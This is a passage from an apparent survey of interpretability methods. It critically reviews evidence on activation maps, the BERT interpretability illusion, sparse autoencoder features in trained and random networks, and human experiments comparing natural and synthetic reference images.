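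Bergam and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which a tiny change to the data ruins the map. They generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the centre of the data, the clusters vanished from the map. In so many dimensions, almost every point is closer to the centre than to any other point, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them. With 2,225 BBC news articles, it took 220 added points to halve the map's silhouette score.

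The reverse happens with outliers, which tend to disappear. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 distant points to the news articles, the clusters on the map remained intact and the new points were placed inside them. This may be the more serious fault for a study of neural networks, because a rare response can end up in the middle of a common group. In an atlas, the average for the cell would then hide it.

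UMAP shares some of these faults. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, it also drew nearly the same clusters for real data and for a version with hardly any separation, although a single added point disturbed it less. *EmbedOR* (2025) measured how far t-SNE and UMAP pull apart points that are close in the original data. On handwritten digits, UMAP left wide gaps between some 1s and 7s that were close by the paper's measure. The paper uses its own definition of closeness to promote its own method, so the exact comparison is less reliable than the general finding.

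One remedy is to cluster the activations directly and use the map only for display. Carter and colleagues tried this with k-means and other methods but found the resulting images less interpretable. That judgement was subjective, and an image that is easier to interpret is not necessarily more faithful to the network.

### A map as a source of hypotheses

A flat map can still reveal a pattern that a later experiment confirms. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used t-SNE to map a network's responses to photographs of house numbers. Each digit formed two clusters. When they looked at the images, they found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other.

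If the network was using some of its capacity to handle this difference, removing the difference should improve accuracy. Rauber and colleagues filtered each image to keep only its edges, then retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for a simple network and by 0.65 for a convolutional one, and the double clusters disappeared from the map. The filter also removed colour, which may have contributed to the gain in accuracy, but the disappearance of the double clusters strongly supports the researchers' reading of the map.

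They also coloured the map by the activation of a single neuron closely associated with the digit 3. The neuron was active for only one of the two clusters of 3s, the one with light backgrounds. It also responded strongly to a 5 that looked rather like a 3 and had a light background. A ranked list would have shown many 3s and suggested the label "3". The map also shows the 3s that the neuron misses, because it includes weak responses.

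However, clusters can appear on a map even when the network has learned nothing. Rauber and colleagues mapped the responses of an untrained network, with random weights, to handwritten digits. On average, 84% of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map were the same digit, compared with 89% for the raw pixels and 98% for the trained network. Most of the grouping was already present in the images. A map of the untrained network is therefore a useful baseline for judging what training has added.

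### A different sample, a different atlas

An atlas shows only activations that occur in its sample. Carter and colleagues used training images to see what the network had learned to recognise, and they note that images from another source would produce an atlas of that source. They often found 100,000 activations sufficient, but this depends on how rare the pattern of interest is. If a pattern appears in one image in a thousand and covers a tenth of that image's positions, a million images will contribute about 100 activations containing it, and 100,000 images only about 10. In a cell with 400 activations, those 10 would make up 2.5% of the average and would hardly affect the picture.

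The grid and the settings of UMAP also affect the result. Large cells may average away an important distinction, as wide bars do in a histogram. Carter and colleagues warn that the same feature can land in different places in the atlases of two layers, and that atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare. They also trace paths across the map, such as one along which the number of people in the picture seems to increase, but they don't know whether these paths are smooth in the original space.

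The same doubts apply to maps of language models. A map can separate texts by source, as BERT's embedding space does with text corpora. Kopf and colleagues mapped PRISM's descriptions of units in GPT-2 XL. They used GPT-2 XL to turn each description into a list of numbers, sorted the descriptions into 50 clusters and displayed them with UMAP. Gemini gave the clusters names such as "Legal and Administrative Affairs" and "Time/Date Related Information".

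This map makes thousands of descriptions easier to browse, but it arranges units by their descriptions rather than their activations. Two units can be neighbours because Gemini described them in similar words, even if they never fire on the same text. Comparing their activations on a shared set of texts would avoid this. Rauber and colleagues did this for image networks, placing neurons close together if their activations rose and fell together, or in opposition, across 2,000 images. The neurons that best distinguished the digit 8 from other digits were scattered across the map before training and close together afterwards.

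## The BERT study: one neuron, four datasets, different meanings

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random directions looked about as coherent as those for single neurons. This gave a reason to doubt the usual inference that a unit detects something if its top examples are coherent. They suggested that the meaning lies in a layer's whole space of activations rather than in its individual neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison with text. They counted how often people found a pattern, and they ranked sentences from four collections instead of one.

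BERT is a language model from 2018. The version in the study turns each word of a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which it revises layer by layer. It also places a marker at the start of every sentence, and researchers often use the marker's 768 numbers in the final layer to summarize the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of these 768 numbers as a neuron.

### Neuron 221

The first collection held 164,246 questions from Quora. The questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked what songs mean, including one by Eric Clapton, so "song titles" seemed a good label. In the second collection, 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences described a character taking out an object,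 such as a business card from a pocket.

Someone who looked at only one collection would have had good reason to choose a label that fails on the other two. The three lists may still share a property that nobody noticed. If so, the neuron has a single meaning that none of the labels captures.

### What the annotators found

A random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences brought the total to 624,712. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and took the ten sentences in a collection that activated each neuron most. They did the same for random directions, and drew other sets of ten sentences at random for comparison. Two annotators noted any property the sentences in each set shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or randomly drawn.

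| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The top sets are clearly more coherent than random sentences. With samples this small, the 95% range is roughly 61% to 91% for neurons and 5% to 31% for random sentences, so the two do not overlap. The range for random directions is 66% to 91%, almost the same as for neurons. A moderate difference between neurons and random directions could have gone undetected, but the results contain no sign of one. The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

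At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (last row), so a pattern that one person working alone finds in ten sentences is weak evidence.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. This average is based on few cases, since each dataset contributed only five to eight of the 25 neuron sets. It also depends on the researchers' judgement of which descriptions meant the same thing.

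### Three causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three sources. One is that the collections occupy separate regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space. A simple linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using its 768 numbers. A neuron's top sentences therefore come from a different region in each collection, and those from one collection need not resemble those from another.

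Pooling the datasets would not have solved the problem. For a given neuron and pair of datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all of the top ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so a pooled top ten would have hidden the other dataset's pattern.

Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. For this, the researchers point to local clustering, meaning that BERT places similar sentences close together. If $x$ is a sentence in a cluster with centre $\mu$, its activation along any direction $v$ splits into two parts:

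$$v \cdot x = v\cdot\mu + v\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first part is the same for every sentence in the cluster. Suppose questions about songs, mathematics and jobs form three clusters whose centres score 5, 2 and −1 along some random direction, and individual sentences differ from their cluster's centre by about 1. The ten highest-scoring sentences will all be about songs, even though the direction has nothing to do with songs. Along another random direction, the mathematics questions might score highest.

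To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar each top sentence was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space, and how similar the top sentences were to one another. If the top ten come from one cluster, the two distributions should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 for the others. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance ($p = 0.0004$), but an overlap of 0.026 is tiny. The result is better evidence that clustering is one cause of the patterns than that they arise "primarily" from local geometry, as the researchers claim.

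Unusual sentences contribute to the illusion. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places. A sentence that ranks highly for so many neurons reveals little about any one of them. But unusual sentences do not fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10%.

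The third cause is that people see patterns too easily. One of the six annotators recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded only 23 in 40 sets.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, there is a direction that leads to more and more sentences about mathematics from any starting point. If it is dataset-level, the direction works only in the region occupied by one dataset. If it is local, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

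Top examples are a poor way to tell these apart. A tight group of songs at the top of the list could come from any of the three. A direction can also correspond to several global concepts at once, in which case its ten highest-scoring sentences may each illustrate a different concept and seem unrelated.

The researchers therefore looked at the whole range of activations. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. They called the pair of neuron and word monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. Five counts can be ordered in 120 ways, two of which are monotonic, so chance alone would make 1.7% of pairs monotonic. In each collection, between 23% and 30% were.

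For 1.9% of the pairs, the count was monotonic in all four collections. This is close to the chance rate for one collection, 1 in 60, but the chance rate for all four is $(1/60)^4$, or about one in 13 million. That baseline may be too low, because the rates within each collection were much higher than 1 in 60. Multiplying those four rates together gives 0.5%, which is still below 1.9%. Common words may also have steadier counts in every collection, which would raise the joint rate even if the neuron had no consistent meaning.

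We can answer this objection by checking whether the count rose or fell in each collection. If the collections were unrelated, the count would rise in all four or fall in all four for only one in eight of these pairs. Instead, it rose in all four for 0.8% of all pairs and fell in all four for another 0.8%, together about 84% of the 1.9%. BERT therefore appears to have some directions that keep their meaning across collections. The words most often involved were common ones such as "can", "is" and "that", so these directions may have more to do with grammar than with topics.

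The same counts also support dataset-level concepts. In the two collections drawn from Wikipedia, pairs that were monotonic in both nearly always changed in the same direction. Between the novels and the Wikipedia passages, about a fifth of such pairs changed in opposite directions, so that as the neuron's activation increased, the word became more common in one collection and rarer in the other.

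The study annotated only the final layer of one old model and looked informally at two earlier layers. Other ways of summarising a sentence might give different results. Bau and colleagues found that AlexNet's neurons match human concepts better than random directions do. The study's results do not contradict this, because Bau and colleagues scored neurons over a whole labelled dataset.

### Random networks

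SAE features are supposed to have a clear meaning, unlike the neurons and random directions in the BERT study, which were not selected for having one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features reflect what a network has learned by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing.

The researchers compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with versions of the same models whose weights were random. As another control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation. A second language model described 100 features of each sparse autoencoder from the texts that activated them, and the researchers tested how well each description predicted where the feature was active.

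The descriptions were often about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones, but close to chance for the noise control. In the smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

A random network can have interpretable features because its input already has structure. Heap and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the input $x$ combines a few active features $z$ from a long list, each with its own direction in a matrix $D$. Passing this input through a layer of random weights $W$ gives

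$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z.$$

The output combines the same few features, but their directions are new. If the word "river" has its own direction at the input, it will normally have one at the output too, and an SAE can find it. The top texts for that feature will all contain "river". The pattern will be real, but it won't come from training. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions. In small experiments, such layers seemed to make the activations even easier to describe with a few features, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more in full-sized models.

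They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. If $p_t$ is the share of the total activation in the top texts that falls on word $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

which is 0 for a feature that responds to a single word and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, this number increased in later layers. In the random models it was generally lower and did not increase in the same way. Training therefore did make a difference, but the accuracy of the descriptions failed to reveal it.

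### Replies in defence of SAE features

According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the result as valid but attributed part of it to the procedure that writes and scores the descriptions. This is plausible, since if descriptions are scored only on whether they predict activations, "the word river" will score as well as a subtle concept.

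Heap and colleagues also report contrary evidence. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that similar scores distinguished a trained one-layer language model from a random one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. Heap and colleagues respond that chess differs from language, where a single rare word often corresponds to a concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare, so the input supplies less ready-made structure. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

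### Random SAEs on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. Every SAE feature has two directions. The encoder direction determines which inputs activate the feature, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the layer's activations. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

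- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the decoder and the activation thresholds can learn.
- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay random and the encoder can learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values must stay at or above 0.8.

The following results come from one SAE design on a middle layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without affecting others.

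| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the restricted SAEs "match" the trained ones. In their tests across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining cases doesn't show that the SAEs perform equally well. Still, the gaps are surprisingly small for SAEs whose main parts are random.

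The frozen encoder is the most relevant comparison for top examples, because the encoder determines which texts activate a feature. About 30% of its features had descriptions that classified new texts with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. As in the BERT study, some random directions had top texts that people or language models could describe. But the fully trained SAE averaged 90% accuracy, so learned features did considerably better on this test.

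The soft-frozen SAE came much closer, at 88%, but its encoder was free to learn. Its decoder was also less random than the limit of 0.8 suggests. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $f$ the direction of some real concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The feature can therefore move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

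which respects the limit and has a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a feature has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given concept, but 0.6 is already far from random.

A defender of SAEs could also argue that features carry meaning in groups, so testing them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and manipulate features individually. When the team probed with the best five features together, the fully trained SAEs outperformed the best restricted ones by only 3% to 8%.

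A separate test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth design recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them.

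They also displayed ImageNet photographs for trained and random SAEs on CLIP, the model of images and captions. They chose photographs that activated the features at several levels, including the middle of the range. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Chanin independently supports this reading in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* His audit of SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, found two of its measures unfit for use and the others noisy and weak at telling better SAEs from worse ones. A small gap between a trained and a random SAE may therefore partly reflect an insensitive test.

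### Baselines for a coherent top set

A coherent top set shows that a unit's strongest responses in one collection come from similar inputs. To judge whether ten sentences are unusually similar, annotators also need random sets from the same collection, mixed in unlabeled. Researchers can then check whether the coherence is specific to the unit by collecting top sets for random directions in the same layer. If those sets are equally coherent, the coherence probably comes from how the layer clusters its inputs.

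Comparing the network with a copy that has random weights tests whether training produced the pattern. For an SAE feature, this requires training a second SAE on the random copy. Korznikov and colleagues also recommend training all three restricted SAEs with the same data and settings as the SAE under study, and repeating the training from several random starts where possible.

None of these baselines would have exposed the conflicting labels for neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise testing an interpretation on several datasets, and their results suggest ranking each dataset's examples separately. If the label fits the top examples from every dataset, it is less likely to describe only a narrow part of the network's input. If it doesn't, examples from the middle of the activation range may show whether the different top sets share some broader property.

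Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning is a controlled change similar to rotating an image. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often SAE features in GPT-2 stayed active after such rewording. In their SAEs, only the $k$ highest-scoring features can be active at once. For rare features (active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), 64.5% of activations remained after rewording when $k$ was 32, and 49.7% when $k$ was 128. Some of these features may respond to specific wording, so a paraphrase could legitimately deactivate them.

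The losses depended heavily on how far above the cutoff a feature's score was. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94.1% of activations disappeared after rewording, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest above it. Top examples normally score far above the cutoff, so they can make a feature look much more stable than it is across the rest of its range.

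## Can people predict a unit's response from example images?

Top examples often fail to separate things that appear together, such as the bird and the branch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that synthetic images can separate them. Synthesis adds what raises the unit's activation, so the image should show what causes the response without the things that usually accompany it in photographs.

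One of their examples suggests that a single synthetic image isn't enough to show what a neuron responds to. The image for one neuron contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they synthesised several images and required them to differ, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

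Olah and colleagues also concede that photographs are more varied than synthetic images and include ones that activate the unit moderately or weakly, while synthesis generally produces only extremes. Still, if synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond, people who have seen them should be good at predicting its response to a new image.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested such predictions for feature maps of InceptionV1. In the basic version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a map strongly, nine that activated it weakly, and two new photographs, one from each end of the map's range. The participant chose the new photograph that seemed to activate the map strongly, rated their confidence, and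 then learned the right answer. The references were either photographs from ImageNet's validation set or synthetic images. The researchers measured activations before the network replaced negative values with zero, because otherwise thousands of images would have tied for the weakest activation.

The first experiment had ten participants and 45 feature maps. Accuracy was 92% with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance (50%) without references. When participants answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and they were highly confident much more often.

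The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of whom knew convolutional networks. These experts did not do significantly better than the others ($p = 0.44$), though a modest difference could go undetected in groups this small. In this experiment, showing nine strong reference images instead of one tended to help, and so did adding weak ones, especially when the references were photographs. A few participants from the first experiment said the weak images let them work by exclusion. If one of the two new photographs clearly belonged with the weak references, the other had to be the answer.

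The same group repeated the basic comparison online in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), with 130 participants for each kind of reference. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Experiment and references | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
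| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second experiment, one strong | 73 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |
| Online repeat, nine strong and nine weak | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% |

People predicted responses more accurately from photographs than from synthetic images in every comparison. The 82% for synthetic images is the highest of three measurements with the full set of references, and in the other two the gap between photographs and synthetic images was 19 points instead of ten. The experiments used different feature maps, which may explain part of the variation.

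Results also varied widely between maps, which the averages don't show. For one map, four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed, so neither kind of image works better for every unit.

To check for biased selection, Borowski and colleagues compared randomly chosen maps with maps picked because they looked interpretable. Participants were slightly more accurate on the picked maps, but the difference was significant only in the combined results for photographs and synthetic images ($p = 0.035$).

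### Why 92% is close to an upper bound

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance possible. They ranked all 50,000 validation photographs by the map's average activation, then paired a weak photograph from the bottom 20 with a strong one from places 91 to 110, within the top 0.22%. Most photographs lie between these extremes, and a participant with only a rough idea of what the map detects could still tell the two ends apart.

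Natural references may also have helped participants because they resembled the photographs in the question. Both came from the same collection and from neighbouring places in the ranking, so they could share backgrounds, lighting and camera angles that have nothing to do with the unit. Suppose a map detects branches, and every photograph near the top of its ranking shows a bird on a branch. A participant who wrongly thinks the map detects birds will still choose the correct photograph. Someone who has seen a synthetic image of a branch will get the same score for correctly identifying what the map detects.

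Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs, so natural photographs are the right test. This is a good defence of the task as a measure of prediction. If someone only wants to know which ordinary photographs will activate a unit, the nine photographs that activate it most are a better guide than synthetic images. But the task can't show whether participants have identified what causes the unit to respond, which synthetic images are supposed to reveal.

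Participants may not have had a nameable concept in mind. The researchers write that participants often surprised them by choosing correctly for reasons the researchers could not work out.

### Covering part of a photograph

In response to comments from reviewers and audiences, Zimmermann and colleagues tested causal understanding directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering part of it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. To do this reliably, they had to work out which part of the photograph mattered.

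The researchers tested 18 feature maps of InceptionV1, with 50 online participants in each of five conditions. One group saw no reference images. The others saw nine synthetic images, nine photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The researchers also calculated how well simple rules would do without any knowledge of the unit.

| Basis for the choice | Accuracy |
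|---|---|
| No references | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred references | between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 5% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63 ± 1% |
| Rule: cover the plainer area | 63% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

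By this measure, synthetic images raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in the occlusion test, although the resulting 67% is 17 points above chance. In the first choice experiment, they raised accuracy by about 32 points and photographs by about 42. In the occlusion test, people without references could already guess that covering the main object would matter, and they were often right. The references improved on the simple rules by only about 4 points.

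If synthetic images isolated causes better than photographs do, their advantage should have appeared here. It did not, and photographs also lost the large lead they had in the choice task. This is what we would expect if much of that lead came from resemblance. (The resemblance was not mainly a matter of class. In the occlusion test, the reference photographs rarely had the same ImageNet label as the photograph in the question.)

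However, the occlusion test was hard enough to obscure a modest difference between the kinds of reference. Each square covered 16% of the image's area, so it could hide several features at once. In some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally, which left little difference to predict, and accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

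### Do synthetic images follow the same path through the network?

Synthetic images might be poor guides to photographs because the network processes them differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for this difference in InceptionV1. They used the output units because the correct label for each is known. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

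For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), for photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and for a synthetic image and a photograph of its class ($s_{\text{syn}}$). They then put the result on a scale equivalent to

$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of unrelated classes do. The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

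Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. But photographs of cats share sofas, carpets and indoor light, which a synthetic image that isolates the cat should lack, so a score somewhat below 1 could be a sign of success. A score near 0 is harder to justify, especially in middle layers that respond to parts of objects, because the photographs and a good synthetic image should at least share the cat's ears and paws.

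The evidence covers only the output units of one network, while the experiments with people used hidden units. Synthetic images also clearly helped people in the choice task, so they must contain some information about natural photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as real examples. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its explanatory images are misleading, while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

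### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

The early experiments all used InceptionV1, a small network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more units and could give each concept its own. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice task with nine networks, from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million.

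The researchers tested 767 randomly chosen units and showed each one to 30 people. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, but most differences between networks were not significant. They designed the study to detect differences of about ten points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

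Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network where the researchers tested both. They left out synthetic images for the transformers because they found no sound way to make them. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial changes made its synthetic images considerably more useful, but photographs were still more helpful.

How easily people could predict a unit's response varied much more between units in the same network than between networks. The researchers tried to predict which units people would find easy from how concentrated a unit's activation was within an image and how rarely the unit fired, but neither measure was useful.

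The most important result for top examples is that accuracy dropped sharply when the photographs in the question came from less extreme parts of the activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on two of the networks, keeping the same extreme references. At the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of the collection does, accuracy was much lower with natural references and close to chance with synthetic ones. With natural references, it dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. About 13,000 of ImageNet's training images lie above the 99th percentile, and the nine references represented them poorly.

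The harder question may have been unfair, because it could be about something the reference images don't show. For a unit like the neuron that responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs, the references would show snow, but the question might be about dogs. The researchers answer that the activations form a single smooth hump, with no separate peak for the strongest images. But two kinds of response can overlap and produce a single hump. If people failed for this reason, the top examples were still inadequate, because they didn't show the unit's weaker response.

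### How much a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues give a mathematical reason why extreme images may reveal little about the rest of a unit's range. They treat the unit as a function $f$ from images to activations, and assume an ideal synthesis program that finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, and both values. They then ask how well anyone could use these images and values to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

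Guessing halfway between the two values is always possible, and it is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$|f(x) - \text{guess}| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

They prove that for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

An invented example with only two pixels shows why. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and two units have the activations

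$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.99x_1 + 0.01x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = 0.01x_1 + 0.99x_2.$$

The units $f$ and $g$ both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. But if only the first pixel is white, $f$ gives 0.99 and $g$ gives 0.01. Someone who knows only the extreme images can't tell which unit they have, so any prediction for this image will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

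These units are weighted sums, far simpler than a unit deep in a network. Guarantees require much stronger assumptions, such as the activation being a linear function of a single number.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that prediction usually fails. The 82% accuracy in the first choice experiment shows that synthetic images can be informative about real units. The same reasoning applies to top photographs. Nine known activations at the top of the range do not determine how the unit behaves at the 99th percentile, so people have to assume that it behaves similarly there. The harder version of the choice task suggests that this assumption is often wrong.

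### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in experiments on people would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop an automatic substitute for these experiments.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) simulates participants' choices using LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look to people. A program compares images in pairs and chooses based on their similarity. The researchers checked its choices against the human data for a ResNet50 and found them a good first approximation, more accurate in early layers than in later ones.

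Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a score for single units that needs no human judgements but correlates well with them. The score also reproduces the ranking of the nine networks, according to *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the Brendel Group's page of additional results. The researchers also tested the score's predictions in a new experiment with people.

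The success of LPIPS in imitating people's choices suggests that people may be solving the choice task by visual matching too. LPIPS compares how images look, and the similarity of two images does not depend on which unit a researcher is studying. Visual matching would also fit the result of the occlusion test, in which comparing whole photographs does not help because both copies show the same scene.

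Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel point out that researchers can optimise anything they can measure at scale. Researchers could therefore use the score to train networks whose units are easier to interpret. But a network trained to do well on a test of extreme images might learn units whose top images look alike but whose weaker responses remain hard to predict. Evaluating such a network would require questions that use images from the middle of the activation range, and preferably occlusion tests too.

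### Human tests of SAE features

Human testing has since moved from neurons and feature maps to SAE features, though some studies use a model as the judge instead. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares features from six vision models, two trained on labelled images and four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv3. It concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily easier to interpret, which agrees with the 2023 comparison of nine networks.

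Participants see a visualization of a feature, its top images, and heatmaps that mark where it is active in those images. In one version of the task, they click where they expect the feature to appear in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

Clicking on the part of a photograph that a unit responds to is harder than choosing between two photographs. Someone who thinks a branch detector responds to birds may choose the right photograph but will probably click on the wrong part of it. A random guess is also less likely to be right. The heatmaps should help participants distinguish things that appear together, such as birds and branches, much as the pixel masks in Network Dissection do.

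The written descriptions can show whether different people see the same thing in a feature's images. In the 2021 occlusion test, participants' choices agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.40 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Participants who had seen synthetic images were relatively inconsistent with one another. Two people can therefore both score above chance and still disagree about what matters in the same reference images.

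## Examples explained and scored by language models

Testing all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL on people would cost over a million dollars at the rate that Zimmermann and colleagues estimated for GoogLeNet. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to another language model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of every neuron and then tested its own explanations, in three steps:

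1. **Explain.** Run about 60,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token (a word or part of a word). Show GPT-4 the excerpts that activate the neuron most, with the activation next to each token, and ask what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the explanation and some other excerpts without their activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token.
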